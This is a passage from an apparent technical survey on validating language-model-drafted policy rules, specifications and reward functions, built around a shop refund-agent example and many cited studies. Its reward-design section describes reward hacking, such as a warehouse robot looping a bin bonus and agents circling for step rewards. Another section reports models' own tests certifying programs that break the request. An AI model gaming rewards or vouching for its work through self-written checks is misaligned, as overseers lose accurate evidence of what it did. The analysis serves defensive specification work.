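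For GPT-5, 81.1% of contracts met this standard. When the model had to write only a postcondition, the figure fell to 13.0%, even though 86.6% of those postconditions passed the ordinary tests. The model had usually left out the description's assumptions about the inputs. For example, one function finds the largest prime factor of a number that is greater than 1 and not prime. Without that restriction, the verifier tried the number 1 and reported an error in a correct program. Company policies also contain many assumptions about when a clause applies, and a drafting model may leave them out unless someone explicitly asks for them.

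Richter and Wehrheim also tested for looseness with mutants, in this case wrong programs that ChatGPT had written (a median of 55 per problem). For GPT-5, they report that 39.5% of contracts rejected every mutant. The paper defines this measure as a share of the contracts with no false alarms, but its discussion of the results treats it as a share of all contracts.

GPT-4o wrote 1,640 postcondition-only contracts, of which 13.4%, or about 220, had no false alarms. The paper reports that 4.8% rejected every mutant, which must be a share of all 1,640 contracts. A 4.8% share of the 220 would be about 11 contracts, too few for the 15 different problems that had at least one such contract.

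Of all GPT-5's contracts, 39.5% had no false alarms and rejected every mutant. That is about 49% of the contracts with no false alarms. These figures apply only when someone already has the inputs on which each mutant goes wrong. When the verifier had to find those inputs itself, the 39.5% fell to 29.9%.

About half of the contracts that looked safe from false alarms were therefore too loose to catch every mistake, but they could still be useful. Lahiri cites a study in which postconditions written by models caught one in eight of several hundred real bugs in Java projects. A loose gate rule can likewise be useful for stopping some bad calls, as long as nobody assumes it stops them all.

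### Errors that example tests miss

Wang and colleagues measured how well example tests detect each kind of error. They started with contracts that matched a reference, made small changes whose direction they could prove, and ran the tests again:

| Change to the contract | Altered contracts | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition too loose | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition too loose | 415 | 334 |
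| Postcondition too strict | 72 | 0 |

The zero comes from how Wang and colleagues built the tests. They got the right answers by running a correct program, and they kept an altered contract only if a program that behaved the same way still satisfied it. The tests therefore had no examples of acceptable behaviour that the program didn't produce. The shop would have the same problem if it tested its gate only on past refunds. If every past refund went to a card, a rule that wrongly forbids store credit would pass.

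Many failures to catch loose contracts had a different cause, which is easier to avoid. The wrong examples broke more than one condition at once. In one task, the altered contract no longer required a number N to be greater than 0, but every test input where N was 0 also broke another condition, so the contract still rejected it. Wang and colleagues recommend wrong examples that each break only one condition. To test whether the refund gate checks for a manager's approval, the shop should try an unapproved $300 refund on a returned, undamaged item sold at full price. If the item came from a final sale, the gate would refuse the refund whether or not it checked for approval.

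Tests can also cover one part of a contract and miss the other. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, built a contract by hand that accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one. But its precondition rejected every input it was supposed to cover, so the contract was useless. They built it to show that this can happen and didn't measure how often models make the mistake.

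A failed test can also be the fault of the testing software. Nair and colleagues ran four drafting systems, all based on GPT-5.6, on 189 tasks. Of the 469 specifications that didn't pass the example tests, 357 triggered errors in the testing software. For the other 112, there wasn't enough evidence to confirm a mistake in meaning.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar difficulty in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They required a specification to accept every reference example for a problem, several hundred on average, and to reject ten altered ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded on 28.05% of 164 problems, GPT-5 on 15.24%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 1.22%.

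These low scores depended on whether a language model could formally prove that each example satisfied the specification. When Yang and colleagues gave it specifications that experts had written by hand, it could prove all the examples for only 30.49% of them. Gemini's specifications therefore did almost as well as the experts', and many of the failures may have occurred because the model couldn't find a proof. Syntax was another obstacle, since about a third of GPT-5's specifications didn't compile.

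No specification that accepted all the right examples failed on the altered ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that small problems leave little room for a specification to be too loose. Their test for looseness was fairly weak, though, because it counted a specification as too loose only if the model noticed and could prove that the specification accepted a wrong answer.

Tool-call gates avoid the problem of proof because a gate returns a verdict on any concrete call. The shop can test its draft on a hundred invented refunds in seconds, but knowing the right verdict for each one is difficult.

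### Comparison with a reference specification

If someone has already written a correct formal version of the policy, a program can compare the draft with that version on all inputs, as Vatsa and colleagues did for cloud access policies.

Wang and colleagues used the same idea to test how often contracts that pass the example tests match the reference. They used contracts from several drafting systems and models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Of the 4,749 contracts that passed every available example, 63.2% were provably equivalent to the reference. The true share may be higher, because a failed proof doesn't establish a difference. For example, in the task of adding two integers x and y, Nair and colleagues' drafting system required the result to equal x + y, while the reference required the result minus x minus y to equal 0. These requirements are equivalent, but the proof search failed.

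The reference may also be wrong. In another of Nair and colleagues' tasks, the reference for the area of a triangle had a misplaced condition, so it constrained the answer only when the base was 0. For a triangle with base 2 and height 3, it accepted an area of 999. The model's draft correctly required 3, but a comparison would have reported that it disagreed with the reference.

Wang and colleagues looked for such mistakes in the 762 reference contracts they used. They picked out 61 that seemed suspicious, and a review found probable defects in 36 of them. The most common was a missing guarantee, which made the reference too loose. The 61 were not a random sample, so the result doesn't show how common defects were among the other references. Yu and colleagues found the same problem in agent policies, where their handwritten airline rules shared the draft's mistake about basic economy.

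A company that has just asked a model to draft its policy usually has no reference version to check the draft against. If it had one, it would probably use that version instead.

### Test cases written by a model

A language model can write test cases from the policy text before any draft of the formal rule exists. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, tried this with Alloy, a language for describing how things in a system relate to each other. They used 43 requirements from teaching exercises, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses". For each requirement, GPT-5 wrote three situations meant to satisfy it and three meant to break it. Of the 258 test cases, 96% were valid when compared with a hidden correct answer.

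The exercises had been online for years, so Cunha and Macedo also had thousands of wrong answers from people learning Alloy. They ran the test cases against these to see how many mistakes each set would miss:

| Test cases per requirement | Average share of wrong answers missed |
|---|---|
| 1 satisfying, 1 breaking | 38.10% |
| 2 of each | 17.02% |
| 3 of each | 9.90% |
| 4 of each | 7.45% |
| 5 of each | 6.43% |

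The improvement suggests that the model wrote varied cases instead of repeating one idea. These averages include only requirements for which every test case was valid (35 of the 43 in the largest set), so they are somewhat optimistic. The exercises were also simpler than most company policies.

For the requirement about enrolment, many students wrote a rule that no professor may be enrolled in a course. But in this exercise a person could be both a professor and a student, and the rule wrongly excluded those people. It also wrongly admitted people who were neither. Only a test case about someone who is both or neither can expose the mistake, so the test cases need to be varied.

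Over three runs, GPT-5's output disagreed with the correct answer on 14 test cases, nine of which concerned the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students had. The intended meaning was professors who teach a course together. GPT-5 also misread "can" as "must" in a requirement about which advertisements users can see. Both mistakes appeared in all three runs.

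If the same model drafts a rule and writes its tests, it can repeat a misreading like this in both, so the rule passes its tests but doesn't match what the policy's author meant. Comparing independently written drafts can also miss the error if the policy's wording misleads every drafter in the same way. Cunha and Macedo's test cases are still useful because a person can read them. An author who sees a professor blocked from teaching someone in an unrelated department will probably notice that something is wrong.

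### How well people judge drafts

Formal rules are hard to review, even for experts. Reviewers labelled the set of specifications that included the shared-elements example, but automated tests later found three with the wrong label and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors. But specialists may agree with each other. Two doctoral students with seven years of Java experience rated 100 contracts for Misu and colleagues. Before discussing their ratings, they agreed almost completely on how loose the contracts were (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely on whether the contracts were adequate overall (0.75). The automated scores matched their final verdict on adequacy for 67 of the 100 contracts.

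Tables seem to help, as ONCOCIN's developers found, although they didn't measure whether people caught more errors.

A paraphrase in ordinary language is easy to read but can hide an important difference between the rule and the policy, as with the policy descriptions in Vatsa and colleagues' experiment. In the refund draft, R2 would become something like "The agent may refund up to $200 when a return has been requested", which a busy manager could easily approve.

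The best results come from concrete examples. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, has a model write several candidate programs for a request. It looks for inputs on which the candidates give different outputs, then asks the user whether a particular output is right. For "Find the shared elements from two lists", it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep duplicates. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it, and they found the work less demanding with it. The study was small and used short programs, so policy authors could see a quite different gain. Lahiri says the design of such interactions is largely unexplored.

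Handing the review to another model is cheaper but can produce many false objections. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of code repairs by language models, GPT-5.6-luna twice audited 73 contracts that defined a correct repair. The audits flagged 34 contracts, 20 of them for being too strict. Three people then judged the strictness of 40 of the contracts without seeing the audits' verdicts. They upheld none of the audits' 11 objections in that sample, and a majority found a different contract too strict. One of the three had helped write the contracts, which may have made that reviewer more lenient.

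### Refuting a rule one case at a time

Each of these methods compares a rule with a substitute for what its author meant, such as a program's behaviour, a reference or a model's reading of the text. A sceptic can therefore object that fidelity can't be verified at all, because a proof relates one formal statement to another and an intention isn't a formal statement. If the author writes the intention down formally, there is still the question of whether that version is faithful.

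Proving that a rule matches the shop owner's intentions would require a complete formal account of them, but a single case can show that the rule is wrong. If the gate would allow a refund that the owner says it shouldn't, the rule is too loose. Cases where the gate and the owner agree give weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how likely those cases were to expose a mistake.

For the refund draft, a few well-chosen cases are enough to expose the errors in R2 and R3. All the items are from normal sales, and only the television is damaged:

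| Case | Owner's likely answer | Draft's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer has asked to return a $150 kettle but still has it | Refuse | Allow | Too loose |
| A customer sent back a $150 kettle without asking first | Refund | Block | Too strict |
| A manager approved a $300 refund for a coat, and the customer kept the coat | Refuse | Allow | Too loose |
| A $900 television arrived broken, and no manager has approved a refund | Unclear | Allow | Depends on the answer |

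The television is a harder case for this method than the others because the owner may never have thought about it. If so, the rule has no existing intention to match, and any answer is a new policy decision. TiCoder lets users answer "undefined" in such cases. A reviewer who must choose yes or no may give an answer that the owner would later reject. People at the shop may also disagree, so someone needs the authority to decide.

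The cases also have to describe what happened to the customer and the item in the policy's own terms, and someone then has to work out what facts the gate would receive. If the shop instead went through all 48 combinations of the draft's conditions, it could still miss the problem with the kettle, because "returned" isn't one of those conditions. A reviewer would see "return requested, $150: allow", take it for P2, and approve it.

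The shop can choose the cases by going through the policy clause by clause. For each condition, it starts with a refund that the policy clearly allows and changes only that condition. P2 gives one case in which the item hasn't come back and another in which the amount is slightly over $200. P3 gives one in which approval is missing and, because approval alone might not be enough, another in which approval is the only condition the refund meets. The owner can judge these cases without reading Cedar, and the shop can rerun them whenever a model redrafts the rules.

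## Agreement between independent drafts as evidence

Asking a policy's author to judge cases takes time, so it is tempting to let drafts check each other instead. The shop could have two models translate its refund policy separately and use a solver to compare the results. If the drafts turn out to be equivalent, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Independent drafts seldom make the same mistake.
2. These drafts agree.
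3. They are therefore probably right.

Engineers relied on this reasoning long before language models, in N-version programming, where separate teams write the same program in the hope that their mistakes will differ. But *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that independently written versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

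### How much agreement proves

Let r be the share of clauses that both drafts get right, w the share that both get wrong, and s the share of those double errors in which both make the same mistake. When two drafts agree, the chance that they are right is

r / (r + w × s)

Suppose each draft gets a clause right 70% of the time, and there are ten equally likely ways to get it wrong. The value of agreement then depends on how the mistakes are related:

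| Mistakes | Both right | Same mistake | Chance that agreeing drafts are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 0.9% | 98% |
| Independent, except that 60% of double errors match | 49% | 5.4% | 90% |
| A fifth of clauses mislead every drafter in the same way | 61% | 20% | 75% |
| All shared | 70% | 30% | 70% |

In the third row, each draft gets the other four-fifths of the clauses right seven times out of eight, so it is still right 70% of the time. When two drafts agree, the chance that they are right rises to only 75%, and when three agree, it falls to 73%. This is because all the drafts agree on the misleading clauses, however many drafts there are, while each added draft can make a random slip that breaks a correct agreement.

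### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Picking two strong models from different companies therefore doesn't make their mistakes independent.

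Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the problem because they list wrong answers to choose from. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that raw agreement depends on how many answers there are and how attractive each wrong one is. A policy clause has no list of options, but an ambiguous phrase can similarly draw drafters to the same misreading.

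Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote often produced a wrong one because models that were wrong tended to choose the same option.

Asking one model repeatedly has a similar weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers to each graduate-level science question from GPT-4.1, an older model. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Agreement correlated with correctness for every model and test that Ding examined, but only weakly. The vote among five samples in NOMOS can therefore remove a model's occasional slips but not its usual misreadings.

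### A correct specification that loses the vote

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function, `can_arrange`, that takes a list of numbers and returns the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Positions count from 0, so the function returns 1 for the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3.

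Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 formal specifications of this function. Five were right. Eight wrongly accepted −1 for any list, even one with a drop in it. Voting picks the largest group of equivalent specifications, so it picked these eight. They would approve a faulty program that never checks position 1 and returns −1 for the list above.

The 30 drafts were generated separately, yet 28 pairs agree on this mistake and only 10 pairs agree on the right specification. Sampling more drafts would make the vote more likely to pick the mistake, because it is the model's most common answer.

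### Round-trip translation

Another way to get a second draft is to derive it from the first. A model translates a clause into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests this method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. At first, the two versions were equivalent for between 45% and 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. For the others, a model looked for the faulty step and redrafted it, which raised the share to between 79% and 95%.

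Passing this test was some evidence that a rule had been translated faithfully. A separate, smaller model compared the original English with the back-translation and judged them contradictory or unrelated for about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. Both figures are rough because that model has known weaknesses on legal text.

The method can't detect a mistake that is preserved in translation into English and back. The English translation of R2 would still say "return requested" instead of "was returned", and a model that translated it back correctly would produce R2 again. The solver would find the two versions equivalent because the model wrote the second from the English translation, without access to the policy.

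Showing a model the original text and the formal rule together may work better than the round trip. *claimcheck* (2026) cites a study of formal mathematics in which DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.85 this way and 0.65 with the round trip, on a measure that penalises both missed matches and false ones.

### Contrapuntal languages

Dai and colleagues tried to make shared mistakes less likely by changing the notation. Their method has four steps:

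1. A model writes ten ordinary formal specifications, called seeds.
2. A program cuts every seed into fragments in two different ways. The fragments from the first set of cuts become the symbols of one new notation, and those from the second set become the symbols of another.
3. The model returns to the English description and writes ten specifications in each notation.
4. A solver compares specifications across the two notations and accepts one only if it can prove that it is equivalent to one in the other notation.

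For example, a seed for the refund policy might read "if the amount is over 200, then a manager approved". The first notation could have one symbol for "if the amount is over 200, then ..." and another for "a manager approved", so the rule would have two parts. The second could have separate symbols for "if ..., then ...", "the amount is over 200" and "a manager approved", so the rule would have three. Renaming symbols can't turn one version into the other, so the model has to work out how to express the rule in each notation.

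The solver chooses the cuts so that this holds for every seed. It also ensures that both notations can express every seed, because a correct specification would never have a match if one notation couldn't express it. Dai and colleagues call such a pair of notations contrapuntal, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies. For `can_arrange`, the matching specifications were the correct ones.

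They compared the method with voting and round-trip translation on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval+ and the harder LiveCodeBench, using GPT-5.4 mini and two settings of Qwen3.6-Flash. A specification counted as correct if it accepted every right output in the tests and rejected a wrong output from every buggy program. These are averages over the three settings:

| | Voting | Round trip | Contrapuntal |
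|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted specifications that were correct, HumanEval+ | 52% | 49% | 60% |
| Accepted specifications that were correct, LiveCodeBench | 43% | 28% | 57% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, HumanEval+ | 73% | 65% | 30% |
| Tasks with an accepted specification, LiveCodeBench | 49% | 52% | 9% |

The share of correct specifications was on average 12.0% higher on HumanEval+ and 42.9% higher on LiveCodeBench than with the better of the other methods in each setting. Among accepted specifications that allowed every correct output, those from the contrapuntal method also caught more buggy programs. On HumanEval+ they caught 98.6%, while the best of the other methods caught 92.8%. The gap was wider on LiveCodeBench, where the figures were 96.2% and 78.3%.

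Even so, about four in ten accepted specifications did not meet the standard, some only because the solver ran out of time. The method also left most tasks without a specification. That was often the right outcome, since only 39% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of the LiveCodeBench tasks had a correct seed. But it means the methods produced specifications for different tasks, and the contrapuntal method may have covered mainly the easier ones. A fairer test would let voting abstain as often.

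Two further results suggest that the design of the notations matters. When Dai and colleagues built each notation from a different half of the seeds and dropped the structural requirements, the share of correct specifications fell by 15%. They also measured how often two wrong specifications made the same mistake (s in the formula above). Writing the specifications in different notations lowered this rate from 25% to 22% on HumanEval+ and from 10% to 6% on LiveCodeBench. The drop on HumanEval+ is small, so shared mistakes remain common even with this method. Both notations come from the same seeds, and most wrong acceptances occurred where none of the seeds was correct.

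### Eight ways a proof can mislead

Formal Context Protocol (FCP) is Shashank's system for checking what AI models produce against the original request. It separates fidelity from conformance, where conformance means that a program or design satisfies a formal reading of a requirement. A solver can often prove conformance, but it can only help find counterexamples to fidelity.

A proof of conformance can give false assurance in eight ways, and FCP looks for a specific kind of evidence for each:

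| Problem | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The requirement is vacuous | A proof that its condition never arises, or that it rules nothing out |
| An assumption excludes something the program itself does | A state the program can reach in which the assumption permits no input |
| The formal reading differs from the text | A case that one reading accepts and another rejects |
| The requirements contradict each other | Inputs for which no output satisfies them all |
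| The request leaves an output open | Two acceptable outputs for the same inputs |
| The requirements are too weak to notice a change | A mutant that behaves differently but violates nothing |
| A requirement holds only while some component, such as an agent's language model, behaves well | A violation that appears once the component may do anything |
| The proof tool, or its model of the program, is wrong | Two tools that disagree, or a result that fails when replayed |

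A person needs to judge only the differences between a requirement's text and its formal reading. To find such differences, FCP has two models formalise each requirement without access to each other's work. A solver then searches for a witness, a case on which the two readings give different verdicts.

A comparison of two readings can miss a difference in their assumptions. One hardware specification told the producer of data not to add anything to a full queue. A model treated this as an assumption that the producer never would, so its requirements did not cover what the queue should do if that happened. An early version of FCP pooled both readings' assumptions before comparing them, which hid the difference, and it wrongly certified four requirements. The current version compares each reading under its own assumptions.

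### Free shipping at $50

Shashank asked three Claude models to write a checkout function for an online store. Two of the function's seven rules were that orders of $50 or more ship free and that adding items must never lower the amount charged. With shipping at $4.99, a $49.99 cart costs $54.98 and a $50.00 cart costs $50.00, so no program can satisfy both rules.

All three models noticed the conflict, and each resolved it differently:

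- Haiku 5.5 charged $4.98 for shipping on a $50.00 order.
- Sonnet 5.5 kept shipping free from $50 and let the total fall.
- Opus 5.5 reduced the shipping charge just below $50, so that a $49.98 cart paid 2 cents.

They each wrote between 134 and 745 tests, and their programs passed those tests. Anyone who trusted them would have concluded that all three programs followed the request.

FCP found the two conflicting carts before any code existed. The store then had to decide which rule should give way, whether the $50 applies before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent.

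### What model-written checks certified

In the hardware study, models wrote formal assertions for four designs, and a prover tested faulty versions of the designs against them. The prover approved 56 of 244 violated requirements, or 23%, because the assertions didn't match the specification. FCP certified none of those 56. All 98 formal readings the models wrote were well formed, but only 44 were equivalent to Shashank's reference.

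On ten programming tasks, the models' programs committed 33 violations, and relying on the models' own tests certified all 33. This shows that tests can repeat the choices of the model that wrote them. It doesn't show how often such tests miss ordinary bugs, because Shashank had planted a contradiction in every request, so every program had to break something. In nine of the ten tasks, all three models resolved the contradiction in the same way. In eight of those nine, their programs gave identical answers on every call tested, so a vote among the programs would have shown no disagreement.

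FCP certified three of the 33 violations, all in a task about gift cards. A card could hold at most $500, and loading $100 or more earned a $5 bonus. The request called for an error on "a load that would take it over" the limit. Read literally, this allows someone to load $495.01 onto an empty card, after which the bonus takes the balance over the limit. Both formal readings and all three programs counted the bonus as part of the load and rejected the load. Many shops might prefer that, but Shashank had chosen the literal meaning as the reference. Because the two formal readings agreed, the solver found no difference between them.

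An earlier step had flagged the phrase as ambiguous, but only for the requirement about the limit. The phrase's meaning also affected the requirement about which loads to accept, which was not flagged. Shashank then had another model formalise the request using the interpretation that neither of the others had chosen, and sent the author every requirement that changed. This removed the three false certificates but also held back 12 of 87 correct ones. Shashank designed the fix after seeing the failure, so it still needs testing on new tasks. It also helps only when someone has noticed the ambiguity.

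### Comparing two kinds of description

Two drafts can also differ in what they describe. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates tests for AI agents from company manuals. A model uses passages from a manual to write a set of checks on the agent's tool calls, such as "the agent must call this tool before that one". From the same passages, it separately writes a world model, which specifies what must be true before each tool can run and what the tool changes.

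A solver then looks for sequences of up to 16 tool calls that satisfy the checks but violate the world model. Finding one suggests that the checks are too loose or the world model is too strict. The solver also looks for sequences that the world model allows and only one check rejects. In one example, the checks required an agent to look up the stock of a monitor and assign a warehouse worker to fetch it, but didn't specify the order. The world model allowed the assignment only after the stock check. The solver returned a sequence that assigned the worker first, and the system added the missing condition.

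Comparing independent drafts resembles the cross-reference verification of expert systems, for which Preece found no measurements. MANTRA provides only part of the missing evidence. Of its 703 generated test cases, 285 made it into the final set. Anand and colleagues inspected the cases that passed the solver's comparison and found none in which the checks and the world model shared an invented rule. They removed a few for other reasons, such as requiring an exact wording. But they didn't plant errors to see how many the comparison would catch, and a condition missing from both the checks and the world model is hard to spot by inspection.

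A model also decides which description to repair when the two conflict, so it could change the correct one to match the wrong one. For the refund policy, a world model might require the warehouse to have received the item before `refund` can run, which would expose the mistake in R2. But if the model had misread "was returned" when writing both descriptions, they would agree, and comparing them would not expose the mistake.

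### What the shop can learn from each result

In Shashank's study, two readings of a hardware requirement disagreed in 45 cases, and at least one was wrong each time. This was nearly guaranteed, because two rules that aren't equivalent can't both match the same reference. The readings agreed in only 11 cases, and in two of those both were wrong. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but both failures came from an ambiguous sentence that the two models read the same way.

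Disagreement between drafts is strong evidence of a problem, although the problem may be in the text being formalized. Dai and colleagues describe a task that didn't specify what to do if one of two words was empty. In one notation, eight of ten specifications required the answer "false", and in the other, all ten required "true". Because the specifications in each notation mostly agreed with each other, only comparing the two sets revealed that the task's author needed to clarify the intended answer.

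The drawback is that people may have to answer many questions. Even on correct hardware designs, FCP accepted only 31 of 104 readings without review. Looser acceptance rules let more readings through but also certified some violated requirements. Shashank counted the questions but didn't measure how long people took to answer them.

For the refund policy, if P3 is a prohibition in one draft and a permission in another, the solver would return a case such as the broken $900 television for the owner to decide. If both drafts use "return requested", the solver returns nothing, and ten more drafts with the same wording would add almost no evidence. The owner should therefore judge the disputed cases first, then some cases from clauses on which all the drafts agree, starting with any ambiguous phrases.

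## Reward functions drafted by language models

Besides putting a gate in front of its refund agent, the shop could train the agent with a reward function, which a language model can draft from the same policy. In the earlier example, the agent earns one point for each complaint it settles and loses ten for each refund that breaks the rules. A gate would block all such refunds, but the reward function only subtracts points for them. An agent that settles eleven complaints by breaking the rules once ends up one point ahead of an agent that settles none.

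A gate rule gives a verdict on one call. A reward function ranks whole courses of action, called trajectories, by adding up the rewards along the way. If the agent receives r₀ now, r₁ after one step and so on, the total, or return, is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount γ is a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the behaviour with the highest return, so a small error can do more damage than in a gate. A gate with a loophole lets through whatever bad calls the agent happens to propose, while a reward function with a loophole trains the agent to use it.

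### Redundant, conflicting and missing rewards

A rule is redundant if it changes no conclusion. Similarly, a reward term is redundant if it never changes how two trajectories rank. Duplicating a single penalty can change the ranking, although doubling every reward does not. A redundant term can still be worth keeping because it may help the agent learn faster.

Rules can contradict each other, but the terms of a reward function can't, because they are numbers that are added together. Badly chosen weights can still make the total favour a trade that nobody wanted, such as one forbidden refund for eleven settled complaints, even when neither term is wrong by itself. This mistake matters only if a forbidden refund can settle that many complaints, which a checker can't determine from the reward function.

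In a reward function, a gap is a situation with no signal. The function gives zero to everything it leaves out, so it treats all of those things as equally good. If it doesn't mention rudeness, the refund agent loses no reward for being rude. Missing signals can also prevent learning. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used DoorKey-8×8, a puzzle in which an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Agents that received a reward only at the goal succeeded 2.3% of the time, because they rarely got there by chance.

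### A loop that pays

Circularity has the most direct counterpart in reward functions. Suppose a robot in the shop's warehouse is holding a returned kettle. It receives a reward of 5 for putting the kettle on the right shelf, which ends the task. As a hint, the drafted reward function also gives +1 for putting an item in a sorting bin, with no penalty for taking it out again. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step.

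The robot can put the kettle in the bin, take it out one step later, and be back where it started after two steps. Each round is worth 0.9² = 0.81 times the one before, so looping forever is worth

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

That is more than the 5 for shelving the kettle immediately. Using the bin once and then shelving the kettle gives 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, also more than 5. The same comparison holds after every round, so the best policy never finishes the job.

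Subtracting 1 for taking the kettle out doesn't quite fix the problem, because the penalty comes one step after the reward and so counts as only 0.9. Each round still earns a net reward of 0.1, so a robot that hasn't yet discovered the shelf could still learn to loop.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added rewards. Klassen (2016) quotes one from 1998 in lecture slides with the same title. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

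Ng and colleagues' solution is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to add this reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 1/0.9, or about 1.11, when the kettle is in the bin and 0 otherwise. Putting it in then earns 0.9 × 1.11 − 0 = 1, as before. Taking it out earns 0 − 1.11, which is discounted to −1 because it comes one step later, so each round adds up to zero. Shelving the kettle immediately is still worth 5, while using the bin first is now worth only 4.05.

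The same cancellation happens on every path. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), a trajectory that starts in s₀ and ends in s_T after T steps gains only

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The second term is the same whatever the agent does. The first shrinks to zero if the task continues forever, the discount is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy's value then shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. Potential-based shaping is therefore the exact counterpart of a redundant rule. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward, apart from rescaling, may change which policy is best unless more is known about the environment.

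If the task can end, the final state needs a potential of zero. Otherwise, if a time limit stops the robot after ten steps with the kettle in the bin, the robot keeps 0.9¹⁰ × 1.11, or about 0.39, for an unfinished job. The guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that many current systems revise their rewards during training, which requires further conditions. Language models don't follow the formula by default, and Wang and colleagues didn't require their drafts to follow it, so none of the drafts carried the guarantee.

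Reward loops differ from circular rules in two ways. First, a checker can find circular rules from their text alone, but whether a reward loop increases the agent's total reward depends on things outside the reward function. With a discount factor of 0.99, the kettle loop would add about 50 instead of 5.26, and if the robot couldn't reach into the bin, there would be no loop. Second, a circular rule usually fails to fire, while a loop that increases total reward becomes the agent's main activity.

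### Errors in drafted reward code

Wang and colleagues describe two early systems, both published in 2024. Text2Reward wrote reward code from a description of the task, and Eureka generated hundreds of candidates and kept those that trained the best agents. Neither explained much about why drafts fail, so Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for 13 tasks and examined the failures. These are the average success rates over ten runs on four of the puzzles:

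| Puzzle | No added reward | One draft | Draft revised after trial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

On the last two puzzles, the drafted reward made the agent worse. On DoorKey-8×8, results averaged 58.3% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 47 points. A separate analysis attributed about 96% of the variation on this puzzle to differences between drafts and very little to chance in training, so one good draft is weak evidence that the next draft from the same prompt will work.

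Two kinds of error recurred. In the first, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, small rewards for routine actions outweigh the reward for completing the task. One draft gave +0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles collecting these rewards and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. In the second, the model got the environment's interface wrong, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for actions.

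Static inspection catches many errors of the second kind. Wang and colleagues ran each draft on dummy inputs in a restricted environment and returned any error messages to the model. When they gave the model a full description of the interface, no draft used an undocumented field or an invalid action. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (2025) studied 600 reward programs for groups of vehicles. It likewise found far fewer runtime and semantic errors when a model analysed the environment's code before drafting. But these checks would miss the +0.02 bonus, because it is valid code. A checker could flag any bonus that the agent can collect more than once, although many such bonuses are harmless.

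### Ranking trajectories by hand

A person who can't judge a formula can often say which of two outcomes is better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses such judgements to score a reward function with a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means a complete reversal.

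Suppose the shop prefers shelving the kettle at once to using the bin first, and prefers either to looping forever. The faulty draft assigns these values of 5, 5.05 and 5.26, so it reverses all three pairs and scores −1. With the potential, the values are 5, 4.05 and 0, and the score is 1. The test works only because someone thought of the loop; if the shop had compared only shelving the kettle with doing nothing, the faulty draft would also have scored 1.

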